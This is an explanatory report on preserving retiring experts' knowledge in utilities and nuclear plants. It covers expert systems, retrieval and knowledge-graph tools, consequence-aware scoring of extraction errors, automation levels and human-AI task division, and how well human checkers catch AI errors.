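In 1985 Aldo Cimino, the Campbell Soup Company's expert on the sterilizers that cook its soup, was about to retire after 44 years. When a sterilizer failed, the company had to throw the soup away unless someone found the fault quickly. According to Jain (1987), in *Expert Systems*, a report for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, Campbell had no replacement for Cimino, so it stored his knowledge as 151 rules on a small computer. Oravec, in *Canning Knowledge*, reports that the company chose the system instead of training apprentices. Both accounts could be true, since Campbell may have had no replacement because it had not trained apprentices.

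An expert system's rules have an "if" part and a "then" part. Suppose one of Cimino's rules had been "if the temperature is falling and the steam valve is open, then suspect the steam supply". The program keeps the facts of the current breakdown in a separate list and compares them with the "if" part of each rule. When they match, it adds the "then" part to the list, which may allow another rule to apply, such as "if the steam supply is suspect and the next sterilizer is also cooling, then check the boiler". This process, called forward chaining, continues until no rule adds anything new. A program can also work backwards, starting from a possible fault and looking for facts that would support it.

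People can trace every conclusion of a rule-based program to the rules that produced it. MYCIN, a medical expert system with about 500 rules, recommended treatments for bacterial infections. When it requested information about a patient, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was trying to apply, and "how" to see which rules had led to an earlier conclusion. In 1977 its recommendations agreed with those of medical experts 72% of the time. But it had no rules about allergies, so it would have recommended tests for bacteria for a patient reacting to pollen.

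### Why rules became the bottleneck

Experts seldom explain what they know as rules, so a specialist called a knowledge engineer had to interview them, write the rules and ask the experts to correct them. Researchers called this slow step the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

Rules also interfere with each other. Jain's teaching example uses only eight rules to diagnose a fever, a cold or good health. If a patient has a temperature of 100°F, a cough and a stuffy nose, one rule records a mild fever and another then replaces it with a cold, because the program stores a single diagnosis. Whoever wrote the rules can spot this by reading all eight, but probably couldn't if there were several hundred.

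The best-documented success of the period took a lot of work. Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called R1, later XCON, to check customers' computer orders and work out how the parts fitted together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that it grew from about 750 rules in 1980 to about 3,500, after more than 50 person-years of work. Around 35% of the added rules covered new types of computer, and almost 40% were major refinements of what the program already covered. The company nearly cancelled the project three times, because managers expected an instant expert and the prototype kept making mistakes. The finished system handled over 97% of orders for one family of computers and repaid its development cost every few months, although maintaining it remained expensive.

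A control room would not get the same return. Digital had a steady supply of similar orders, which gave the developers test cases and paid for the upkeep. Bobrow and colleagues warn that a problem that comes up only once every six months provides too few test cases, and serious emergencies are much rarer.

Equipment changes can also make the rules useless. At Xerox, developers spent three months on a system for diagnosing faults in a troublesome computer disk unit, and then the project paused for three months. By the time they resumed, Xerox had replaced the unit with a simpler one that technicians could repair by swapping a single circuit board.

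Large language models remove much of the work of writing rules, because they can use ordinary text. But people still have to check that the text is accurate and keep it up to date.

### Four ways to store knowledge now

The simplest way to record expert knowledge is to annotate an existing procedure. For example, an engineer might add a note beside the step "open the substation breaker" saying that on this feeder the operator must also confirm that the tie switch is open. The operator can read the note beside the step, or a language model can find the step and quote both. Anyone can trace the note by its author and revision number and correct it through the plant's usual process for changing procedures, which is slow but reaches every reader. However, an operator who opens the wrong procedure will not see the note, and some knowledge, such as how a grid behaves under stress, does not belong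 to any particular step.

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between things, much like the concept maps that experts draw with an interviewer, but in a form that software can search. If an operator asks what could put current on a feeder, the program follows the links into that feeder and lists a tie switch, even if the operator has never heard of the switch. People can trace the answer if each link records its source, and they can correct it by changing one link. Building the graph is harder than correcting it, because its designers have to decide which kinds of things and links to allow, notice when two names refer to the same switch, and record conditions. For example, a bare link from the switch to the feeder does not show that current flows only when the switch is closed.

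Retrieval over interview transcripts needs less structure. In Cervera's Expert Mind design, software converts each item the expert has approved into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It stores the embedding with the item's source document, capture date, type, subject and confidence score. The software also converts each question into an embedding and finds the stored items closest to it. The language model's answer cites the items it used. Readers can open those items, and correcting one affects the next answer without retraining the model.

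Searching for items with similar wording can miss the ones an operator needs. An operator who asks whether a crew can start work once the breaker is open may not get the item about the tie switch, because the question doesn't mention ties. The confidence score is also a problem because it depends on how many source documents support an item. The backfeed path would get a low score because only one person knew about it, which is also why it was urgent to record.

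Cervera proposes a pilot evaluation with 5 to 10 people but does not yet report results. The original expert would rate a sample of the answers on a five-point scale, and other specialists would rate answers without seeing the source items. A separate comparison would show whether new staff learn faster with the system. Judging by similar systems, Cervera expects 78% to 85% of factual answers to be accurate at first, and relies on experts approving items to reach the target of more than 85%. Even if the system just met that target, about one answer in seven could be wrong, so an operator would still have to open the source before acting.

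The fourth way is to train a model further on the organisation's own text, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. The model then answers from its weights without looking anything up, so it has no stored passage to show the reader. Developers who find a wrong fact usually have to train the model again and check that nothing else has changed. Training is therefore a poor way to store one fact about one switch, but it can help a model handle a field's vocabulary. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Atomic Canyon, a Californian company, trained its FERMI models on 53 million pages of nuclear documents. The company uses the models to improve search. Developers can combine the methods, using a specially trained model to find the records and retrieval to supply the facts and citations.

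### What the nuclear industry has built

The Electric Power Research Institute has built an internal tool that gives its staff access to more than 30 years of knowledge about decommissioning nuclear plants. The first version searched documents by meaning and did not use a language model to write answers. For the second version, developers had a language model pick out terms and links and compared them with a standard vocabulary from the International Atomic Energy Agency. They then combined the resulting knowledge graphs, one for each document, with the earlier search.

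EPRI tried to save its experts' time by having a language model write the questions for testing the search, which experts then reviewed. This had limited success, and EPRI's standard is still a test set compiled by experts. The second version produced "promising preliminary results" on such a test, but EPRI gives no figures. The first version used only public documents, so it could not have contained knowledge that existed only in an expert's memory.

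In August 2026 Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, NIVA, was available to nuclear plants across North America, after a six-month pilot. The company developed it with EPRI, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Energy Institute. Staff can ask questions in plain language and get answers that cite the source records. They can also search the industry's reports of past events by meaning instead of keywords. A function to guide troubleshooting is still in development. Atomic Canyon calls the pilot successful but gives no error rate.

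The same company's Neutron platform works inside a single plant, using that plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that the first installation, announced in November 2024, was at Diablo Canyon in California. Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* reports that Neutron uses retrieval and that the plant's owner hopes to cut document searches from hours to seconds. The closest to a measured result is from the reactor designer NuScale (2026), which found in its own trial of a different product that AI could reduce the time needed to find relevant information by up to 80%.

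That figure measures speed, and a fast search can still return an outdated drawing. Operating experience reports contain lessons people learned the hard way, so these tools can spread some expertise, but the tools search only what someone has already written.

### Turning a remark into a stored item

Suppose the veteran from the Midwestern cooperative had told an interviewer, "Don't trust that line just because the breaker's open. It can come back at you through the tie." A program could store that warning verbatim, but a newer operator would not know which line or tie the veteran meant, or when the warning applied. A usable item might look like this.

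| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Current can reach feeder 7 from the neighbouring circuit through tie switch 14, even when the substation breaker is open |
| Conditions | Applies when switch 14 is closed; the switch is normally open |
| Action | Confirm the position of switch 14 before treating the feeder as isolated. Other sources may exist, so still test the line for voltage |
| Source | Interview with the veteran, 12 May, with a link to that point in the recording |
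| Field check | A line crew found the switch on 20 May and confirmed which circuits it joins |
| Knowledge owner | The engineer responsible for the circuit map, by name |
| Expiry | 20 May next year, or as soon as anyone alters either circuit |

Expert Mind's design has a place for the source and date, but it lists no fields for conditions, an owner or an expiry date. The interviewer would get the conditions by asking when the problem can happen. The field check should involve someone other than the veteran, because the veteran may remember a switch that a contractor removed years ago. If the check confirms the path, the cooperative should correct the map at once, because many people will look at the map without asking the AI tool.

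The knowledge owner is the named person responsible for keeping an encoded item correct. The veteran would be a bad choice because the owner has to remain after the veteran retires. The cooperative must name a new owner whenever the current one changes jobs. Digital did something similar with R1, sorting reported problems into types, such as a wrong part description or a missing rule, and making a specific person responsible for fixing each type.

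An expired item should stay visible, with a warning that nobody has checked it recently. If the software deleted it and nobody had corrected the map, newer operators would again lack the information. Reviewing 2,000 items once a year, at 15 minutes each, would take their owners 500 hours, not counting visits to the equipment. A plant that can't spare those hours would do better to store fewer items.

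The cooperative should also test whether someone else can use the item. When engineers at Xerox were building a system for designing the paper path in copiers, they first wrote down what the experts knew and then solved new design problems by following the document strictly. This exposed knowledge the experts had been applying without mentioning. The cooperative could give a newer operator the item and a simulated outage, and see whether the operator checks the switch.

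### How stored knowledge goes wrong

A language model can write a fluent answer that its sources do not support. Suppose an operator asks about feeder 9 and the store has an item only for feeder 7. The model may write that feeder 9 has a similar tie switch and cite the feeder 7 item. The answer looks reliable until somebody opens the citation. EPRI wants experts to stay involved partly because of such fabricated answers. Developers can make them easier to catch by displaying the stored item beside the answer and by testing the tool with questions the store cannot answer, where it should respond that it found nothing.

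A workaround may also be recorded as good practice. Suppose a pump's alarm often goes off for no reason, so a veteran silences it and checks the pump by hand. The interview records this accurately, and the language model files it under best practices, one of the categories in Cervera's design. The veteran approves the item because it describes what they do. A newcomer who follows it may silence the alarm without knowing how to check the pump. Someone with authority over the plant's procedures should review such items in addition to the veteran. If the plant keeps the item, it should also record why the workaround exists and that the alarm needs repair.

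Facts also go out of date when a plant changes. After a plant replaces a pump, ten years of notes about the old one may match an operator's question better than the short manual for the new one. If each item includes the ID numbers of the equipment it describes, software can list the items to recheck whenever an engineer approves a change. Expiry dates help with changes that nobody reported, like the unrecorded modifications to the feeder.

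Finally, a condition can get lost. A language model asked for a short answer may write that the tie switch can feed the line but omit that this happens only when the switch is closed. Software that cuts transcripts into passages can cause the same error if the condition falls in the next passage. The shortened statement reads well and shares most of its words with the original, so a test that counts matching words or facts will score it highly.

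### Scoring the errors that matter

In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in air traffic control. A controller may clear a pilot to climb to a certain altitude "after RIVER", meaning after the aircraft passes the navigation point RIVER. Without that condition, the aircraft may climb too early.

The researchers took 500 real instructions from US and European radio traffic, and five controllers marked the actions and details in each. Eight language models then had to extract the same information. The standard score, F1, combines the share of details a model found with the share of its reported details that were right, counting all details equally. For the second score, 40 controllers from China, Singapore and India rated how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each type of information. Altitude, runway and call sign (which identifies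 the aircraft) got a weight of 1, and radio frequency got 0.4.

For each action in an instruction, the consequence-aware score is

exp( Σ wᵢ log(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

where wᵢ is the weight of detail i, mᵢ is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if it didn't, and ε is 0.00001. An action that the model misses altogether scores zero. Under a weighted average, several correct minor details can make up for a wrong altitude, but this formula prevents that. In one example, a wrong altitude scored 0.68 on the weighted average and 0.02 on this formula. A wrong name for the controller the pilot should contact, a much less serious error, scored 0.92 and 0.39.

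| Model | Ordinary score | Consequence-aware score | Everything required correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, given only definitions | 0.737 | 0.541 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given only definitions | 0.667 | 0.487 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with rules and examples | 0.773 | 0.707 | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B, given only definitions | 0.308 | 0.109 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B, after further training | 0.772 | 0.686 | 58% |

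The second score was lower for all eight models. The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of ε, so it does not measure how likely an accident is. But the main rankings of the models stayed the same when Chang and colleagues varied ε. Controllers also rated the acceptability of 200 of the models' outputs, and these ratings are better evidence for the consequence-aware score. Its correlation with them was 0.68, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary score.

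Conditions were among the hardest details to extract. On average, four of the models extracted 19% of the conditions exactly when given only definitions and 54% when given rules and examples. Some of the misses were probably errors about where a phrase began or ended, which would matter less in flight. Stronger models are now available and would probably miss fewer conditions.

The further training of Qwen3-8B penalised mistakes on critical details more heavily. With ordinary training on the same examples, the model's consequence-aware score was only 0.515, so the heavier penalties helped considerably. The result is also consistent with the approach used in the nuclear tools, where training teaches a model to handle the language of a field while the facts stay in documents that people can correct.

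In a second experiment, the models judged 1,000 pilot readbacks, in which the pilot repeats the controller's instruction so that the controller can catch mistakes. The researchers had put errors into 700 of them. GPT-4o-mini rated readbacks as less dangerous than they were in 46% of cases and Qwen-plus in 5%, although the two models had almost identical consequence-aware scores on the first task.

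Further training made the models much more accurate at rating the danger, but not always less likely to underrate it. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 24% to 94%, but the share of readbacks it underrated also rose, from 3% to 8%. Before this training, it had probably treated almost every readback as wrong, which would be useless to a controller but would rarely make a dangerous error look harmless.

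The researchers deliberately included far more errors than real traffic contains, so these rates do not predict what would happen in a control tower. They also did not test tools that retrieve stored knowledge. But switching instructions on an electricity grid also include a device, an action and often a condition, so a utility could test its own tool in much the same way. Its experienced operators would identify the details that matter most, and the developers would count how often the tool's answers lose them.

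## Dividing the work between experts and AI tools

A cooperative that has recorded its tie switch correctly still has to decide how an AI tool should use the record. The tool could show the record when an operator asks, warn an operator who is about to isolate the feeder, or work out the whole switching sequence. Vendors tend to describe all three as support for experienced staff, and to check that claim managers need to look at how each use affects the staff.

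### A test for support and replacement

After a tool has been in use for some months, a manager can ask who forms the first judgement on each case, who could do the work without the tool, and whether the number of such people is falling. The tool supports experts if people still reach their own view and as many of them can work without it as if it had never been introduced. It is replacing them, even if nobody loses a job, if the first judgement comes from the tool and fewer and fewer people could do the work without it.

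The words "would have been otherwise" are needed because experts are retiring anyway. Suppose six operators can restore a feeder unaided today and retirements will leave four. A tool that helps train a fifth counts as support, while one that leads managers to stop training people counts as replacement, even though the same two veterans retire either way.

A tool that only gives advice is harder to classify when operators always follow it. Suppose it recommended 400 switching sequences last year and the operators accepted them all. They may have checked each one and found it correct, or they may have stopped checking, and the acceptance rate would be the same either way. To find out, the manager could have operators write down their own sequence for a sample of cases before they see the recommendation, and run a simulated shift without the tool. The tool is an adviser if the operators cope,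 and otherwise it has been making the decisions.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction for software tools that aviation companies use. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. Otherwise, if a safety-related activity relies on the output, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

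The same tool can support people in one task and replace them in another. The trade magazine POWER reports that each nuclear reactor generates 5,000 to 7,000 tickets about equipment problems a year. According to Bradley Fox, who runs the supplier Nuclearn AI, AI systems at almost every US nuclear utility now handle some of this work, and senior engineers no longer have to sort the tickets. This supports the engineers in their harder work but replaces them in sorting. That matters if they learned to recognize early failures by reading dull tickets. A plant could test this with little effort by having a trainee sort twenty tickets a week before seeing the software's classification.

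Fox's other example is the schedule for a refuelling outage, which has about 15,000 activities. Less experienced planners use AI to look for tasks they have missed. If the planner drafts the schedule before the software looks for gaps, the planner still makes the first judgement.

### Four stages of a task

A manager can divide work more precisely by breaking a task into stages. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For the feeder, software might gather alarms and switch positions, work out which sections could still be live, choose a switching sequence, and open the switches. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. They might automate the gathering completely, share the analysis between software and operator, and leave the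 decision and the switching to the operator.

Parasuraman and colleagues recommended that designers first judge each choice about what to automate by its effect on people, including their workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills. Designers would then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

Earlier researchers had used a single scale of automation. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces the best-known one, Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. At level 4, the computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take. At level 5, it carries out the action if the person approves, and at level 6, it tells the person in time for them to stop it. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. A single number cannot describe a tool that gathers all the information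 automatically but makes no decisions. Sheridan later said he had meant the scale only as a rough way of thinking, not as a guideline.

Critics of the four stages also include Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, who accept that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Klein's work on fire officers supports this view, because the officers usually knew what to do as soon as they recognised the situation and so had no separate stage of deciding. A tool that takes over the analysis for such people probably takes over most of the decision as well, even if they still carry out the action.

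Time limits can have the same effect. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), a joint article by researchers and grid, rail and air traffic operators, reports that grid engineers have simulators and forecasts but still look for solutions by hand, relying on experience, and test each one in simulation. They must decide early enough for an action to take effect before the deadline. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself at 14:30 and a power station needs 20 minutes to change its output, the engineer must decide by 14:10. A recommendation at 13:50 leaves time to look for a better option and simulate it. One that arrives at 14:08 leaves time only to accept or reject it, so in practice the software has made the decision.

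Railway operators are considering two ways to divide the work of rescheduling trains after a disruption. In the more automated one, software detects the problem, chooses a new schedule and carries it out, while supervisors review the results and adjust settings such as which trains have priority. In the other, dispatchers and an AI assistant both propose solutions and check each other's. This shared design can pass the test for support if dispatchers often propose first, but the more automated one will probably fail it within a few years because its supervisors do not practise rescheduling.

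### The levels in European aviation

EASA based its own scheme on the four stages and added how much authority the person keeps. The sub-levels below come from its March 2024 guidance, and Level 0 comes from its 2026 conference paper.

| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not applicable | Processing of sensor data |
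| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full | A predicted flight path on a controller's screen |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A | Acts automatically, while the person can check every decision and stop every action | Full | Setting up the aircraft for landing once the pilot has decided to approach |
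| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and can reallocate tasks with the person as they work | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that talks with the pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the person steps in after an alert | Limited | One operator overseeing a fleet of drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | |

At Level 2B, for example, the system might control the aircraft's speed during a descent while the pilot controls its attitude and trim. The pilot would leave the throttles alone because EASA does not allow the person and the system to perform the same task at the same time. The agency's 2024 guidance ruled out machine learning, for now, in the components with the strictest safety requirements. A draft that EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends the guidance to Level 3.

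These levels describe authority as the designers intend it. A tool whose suggestions pilots always accept is still Level 1B, with full human authority, even if they give those suggestions little thought. EASA uses the levels to decide how much evidence to ask for. An airline that wants to know whether its pilots still judge for themselves has to measure that separately.

### When people and AI decide together

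Many designs have the AI system recommend a decision and a person make the final choice, in the hope that each will catch the other's mistakes and the pair will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

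They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The human-AI pairs beat people working alone by 0.64, but they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 on average, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.39.

When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed people working alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same screen layout for two tasks and an AI system that was 73% accurate at each. People sorting photographs of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues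 suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

If they are right, a trial with current staff won't show an organisation that is losing its experts how well people will work with the tool once those experts have left. Veterans and the tool may do better together than either would alone, but the veterans' less knowledgeable successors may perform worse than the tool and still overrule it when it is right.

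The type of task also mattered. The pairs fell short of the better performer by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options. They did better by 0.19 when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI both worked on the whole decision. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task in advance. The average gain in those three was 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could be anything from a clear loss to a large gain.

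The result is less discouraging than it looks. The comparison is slightly unfair to the human-AI pairs, because whichever of the person or the AI scored higher alone may have been partly lucky. Organisations often don't know in advance which of them is better. The experiments varied widely, and many used online workers rather than professionals. They measured average performance, but a control room may accept slightly worse decisions on average if the person prevents a rare disastrous one. The experiments offer little evidence on whether people do prevent such decisions.

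Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for experiments with generative AI, extracted the results and pooled them. The set barely overlaps with the earlier one. By October 2026 it held 1,955 results from 420 papers, and people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than the better of the two working alone. The researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may contain errors.

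In the newer experiments, human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This supports dividing the stages instead of having both make the whole decision, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The two analyses disagree about whether explanations help. Showing people the AI's reasons made no clear difference in the earlier analysis, but was associated with larger gains over people working alone in the newer one. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 result, offers a possible reason. Explanations were associated with a gain over the better of the human or AI alone when people also learned whether each decision had turned out right, and with a loss when they did not. Control-room operators rarely get this feedback, because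 after following a recommendation they seldom find out what the alternative would have done. A simulator can provide it by running both options.

### Teammate or tool

Researchers also disagree about whether designers should aim to build AI systems as teammates or as tools. A teammate maintains its own model of the situation, raises issues without being asked and can propose changes to who does what, much like a system at EASA's Level 2B. A tool does a defined job within limits that people have set.

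Tsamados and colleagues argue for treating AI tools as teammates. Under supervisory control, the usual alternative, designers fix the division of work in advance and people monitor the automation. When something unforeseen happens, that division no longer fits, and the people monitoring may have lost track of events. Tsamados and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly forces. The army's investigation found that operators often lost track of the aircraft on their screens. Language models take instructions in ordinary words, so people could change the division during the work.

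The storm outage at the cooperative shows why teaming is attractive. If a line crew had reported a voltage that was inconsistent with the map, a system that pointed out the mismatch immediately would have been more useful than one that waited for a question. The Patriot accidents are evidence that supervision can fail, but they don't show that teaming would have worked, and Tsamados and colleagues list obstacles that designers would have to overcome first.

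People expect a colleague to notice when a problem is beyond them and say so, and the argument for treating AI as a tool rather than a teammate starts from that expectation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by an expert committee with the US Air Force in mind, takes the idea of teams seriously but warns that machine learning can fail on data only slightly different from its training data, leaving people with unplanned work. It describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. EASA's guidance on teaming acknowledges that AI systems represent a situation without being aware of it, and uses the term "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading.

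Supporters of tools also argue that more automation need not mean less human control. A protective relay disconnects a faulty power line faster than any person could, but engineers choose its settings and can test it whenever they like.

Even some enthusiasts for AI teammates want a human to be responsible when something goes wrong. RAND's commentary *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) advises companies to introduce AI systems like new employees, starting with less critical tasks, but also to give every system a documented human owner, "not a committee".

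Much of the disagreement is about whether a system can recognise cases it is not fit to handle. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, and a plant can test for this ability by giving the system situations that its records do not cover. Until a system passes, the safer design for a control room is probably a tool with fixed limits that also points out discrepancies without being asked.

### Five jobs for one expert

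Under either design, an experienced person still has to share knowledge with interviewers, validate stored items, make decisions on ordinary shifts, take colleagues' calls about rare cases, and teach. All five jobs must fit into the same working week. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a senior grid operator who works 40 hours a week and will retire in two years.

| Role | Hours a week | How the operator spends them |
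|---|---|---|
| Decision maker | 16 | Two shifts at the desk |
| Teacher | 8 | One shift beside a successor, who decides first |
| Validator | 5 | Checking 12 new items and rechecking 8 old ones, at 15 minutes each |
| Handler of rare cases | 4 | Two hours in the simulator and two advising colleagues |
| Source of knowledge | 3 | One two-hour interview and an hour of corrections |
| Other | 4 | Shift handovers, meetings and paperwork |

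Validation is the job most likely to grow, because software can draft items much faster than a person can check them. If the number of new items rose from 12 to 40 a week, validation would take 12 hours instead of 5. If the expert took the extra seven hours from teaching, the successor would get only one hour a week. The only person able to replace the expert would then learn almost nothing, even though the store of knowledge was growing quickly.

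Checking the tool's answers could take even more time. If the tool answered 200 questions a week and the expert spent six minutes on each, checking would take 20 hours. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases. The study recorded how participants felt but not how many errors they caught, and a wrong mark does less damage than a wrong switching order. Still, a plant that plans to make its best operator a full-time checker should expect that person to dislike the job and perhaps retire sooner.

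Managers can protect the expert's teaching hours by combining teaching with collecting material for new items. The successor decides first, the expert corrects the decision, and somebody records the corrections. Other staff can take over work that does not need the expert. The National Academies' committee recommended that the Air Force create an AI maintenance workforce to look after databases, check whether models still suit current conditions and decide when to retrain them. A utility could give most of that work to an engineer with far less experience of the grid than the expert.

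### One loop at a time

Organisations that want AI to do more than advise often plan to increase its authority in steps. Industrial plants contain many control loops, which measure something, compare it with a target and adjust the equipment, for example by opening a valve when the water in a boiler falls too low. In advisory use, which engineers call open loop, the AI system recommends an adjustment and an operator makes it. In closed loop, the system makes the adjustment itself.

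At an energy conference in March 2026, Ahmed Wafi of Schneider Electric, which sells industrial control systems, recommended that plants start by having engineers and operators review the AI's advice. Plants would then let the AI control one loop at a time, moving on to the next when the team is confident enough. With this approach, a mistake affects one loop instead of the whole plant, operators can go back to manual control, and evidence of how well the AI works comes from the plant's own equipment instead of a supplier's demonstration.

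The people making this case also sell the technology for the next step. Wafi said an oil company had used Schneider's AI to cut unplanned shutdowns in one unit by 25%, but that figure comes from Schneider, the seller. Cody Falcon of ABB, another supplier, described a scale from level 0, fully manual, to level 5, a plant that runs with nobody present. About 80% of ABB's clients are at levels 1 or 2. He said the obstacle to moving up was operators' lack of trust, not the technology. That may be true of some plants, but operators can also have good reasons for distrust. For example, the veteran at the cooperative would have been right to keep an automatic system away from a feeder whose records omitted the backfeed path.

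Confidence in the system is also a poor reason to move past the advisory period. If operators accept every recommendation during that period, their agreement is weak evidence that the system is right. Recording the operator's own choice before showing the recommendation, at least for a sample of cases, would give the plant independent evidence. Six quiet months may still not include the conditions that make a loop dangerous, so the plant should also run those conditions in a simulator.

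The more serious objection is that every step takes away practice. Suppose a plant closes one of its eight loops every six months. In the fourth year, when the team must judge whether the last loop is ready, its members will not have adjusted most of the others by hand for years, and recent recruits will never have done so. They may object less often because they know less about what could go wrong. Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA were also concerned that people's knowledge and abilities would decline if AI took over tasks, and about two-thirds rejected at least one of the eight uses of AI they were asked about.

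The plant can build the test for support into the plan. Before closing a loop, managers would decide how many people must remain able to run it by hand, for instance two on each of five shifts, or ten in all. They would test these people in the simulator every year. If only eight passed, the plant would return the loop to manual control until it had trained two more, and would not close another loop in the meantime.

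## How well people catch an AI tool's errors

A plant that keeps enough people able to run its loops by hand also expects them to notice when the AI is wrong. How much their checking helps depends on three rates that the plant can measure.

### The arithmetic of checking

Let e be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong. A checker catches and corrects a share c of those errors, and wrongly overrides a share f of the outputs that were right. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

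e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the errors the checker missed, and the second those the checker introduced. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions, with e = 2%, c = 60% and f = 1%. It gets 20 wrong, and the checker catches 12 of them and misses 8. The checker also overrides about 10 of the 980 correct outputs. That leaves about 18 errors, compared with 20 without a checker. The table shows the results for the same checker with better and worse tools.

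| Tool's errors in 1,000 decisions | Missed by the checker | Introduced by the checker | Total with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| 20 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 10 | 10 |

This checker halves the errors of a poor tool but adds errors to the output of a good one. It makes no net difference when the tool is wrong about 1.6% of the time.

A simple count treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. An operator who rejects a correct switching sequence may delay a crew by half an hour, while one who accepts a wrong sequence may cause somebody to touch a live line. Suppose one missed error does as much harm as 20 wrong overrides. For the tool that makes 10 errors, the harm without a checker is 10 × 20 = 200 units. A checker who misses 4 of those errors and makes 10 wrong overrides reduces it to 4 × 20 + 10 = 90. The checker is then well worth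 having, even though the number of errors rises from 10 to 14.

Real values for these rates come from a breast-screening experiment at Strasbourg University Hospital. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists check first readings of mammograms from 220 women, of whom 85 had cancer. A commercial AI system had done about half of the first readings, and five other radiologists the rest. The four radiologists saw the first reader's marks and could accept them, remove them or add their own.

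Counting each breast separately, there were 1,760 double readings. The first reader was wrong in 446, and the second readers corrected 213 of those, so c was 48%. They also overturned 68 of the 1,314 correct readings, so f was 5.2%. The share of wrong decisions fell from 25% to 17%. If the same radiologists had checked a tool that was wrong only 2% of the time, with the same c and f, they would have raised the number of errors from 20 to about 61 per 1,000 decisions. Their f would probably be lower in ordinary work, because the test included far more cancers than screening normally finds. When a tool is rarely wrong, a small change in f affects the number of errors more than a large change in c.

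The checking reduced missed cancers only slightly, from 52 to 45. Second readers recovered 20 of the cancers that first readers had missed, but dismissed 13 that first readers had marked correctly. Most of the overall improvement came from removing false alarms, which fell from 394 to 256.

### Shared blind spots

An organisation that finds c too low may add another checker. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If their misses are correlated, the share that gets past both is p² + r·p(1 − p), where p is the share each one misses and r is the correlation, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they miss exactly the same errors). With p = 10% and r = 0.5, 5.5% of errors get past both (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09).

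A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. In the Strasbourg data, first readers missed 14% of the cancers they saw, and 12% were missed in the final decisions. If the misses had been independent, about 6 would have coincided, but 32 did, which gives a correlation of roughly 0.6. Some cancers are hard for anyone to see, and seeing that the first reader had marked nothing may also have reassured the second readers. The data do not show how much each cause contributed.

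A tool trained on an expert's own judgements may share that expert's blind spots. Suppose the Midwestern cooperative trained a tool on ten years of its operators' switching sequences. Operators who worked from the outdated map never allowed for the backfeed path, so the tool would not either. A newer operator who checked the tool's sequence against the same map would approve it, however careful they were, and a second would probably do the same. A voltage test on the line would catch the error because it does not depend on the map. If the tool had learned from the veteran instead, it might allow for the tie switch, but the veteran would be poorly placed to find its remaining mistakes.

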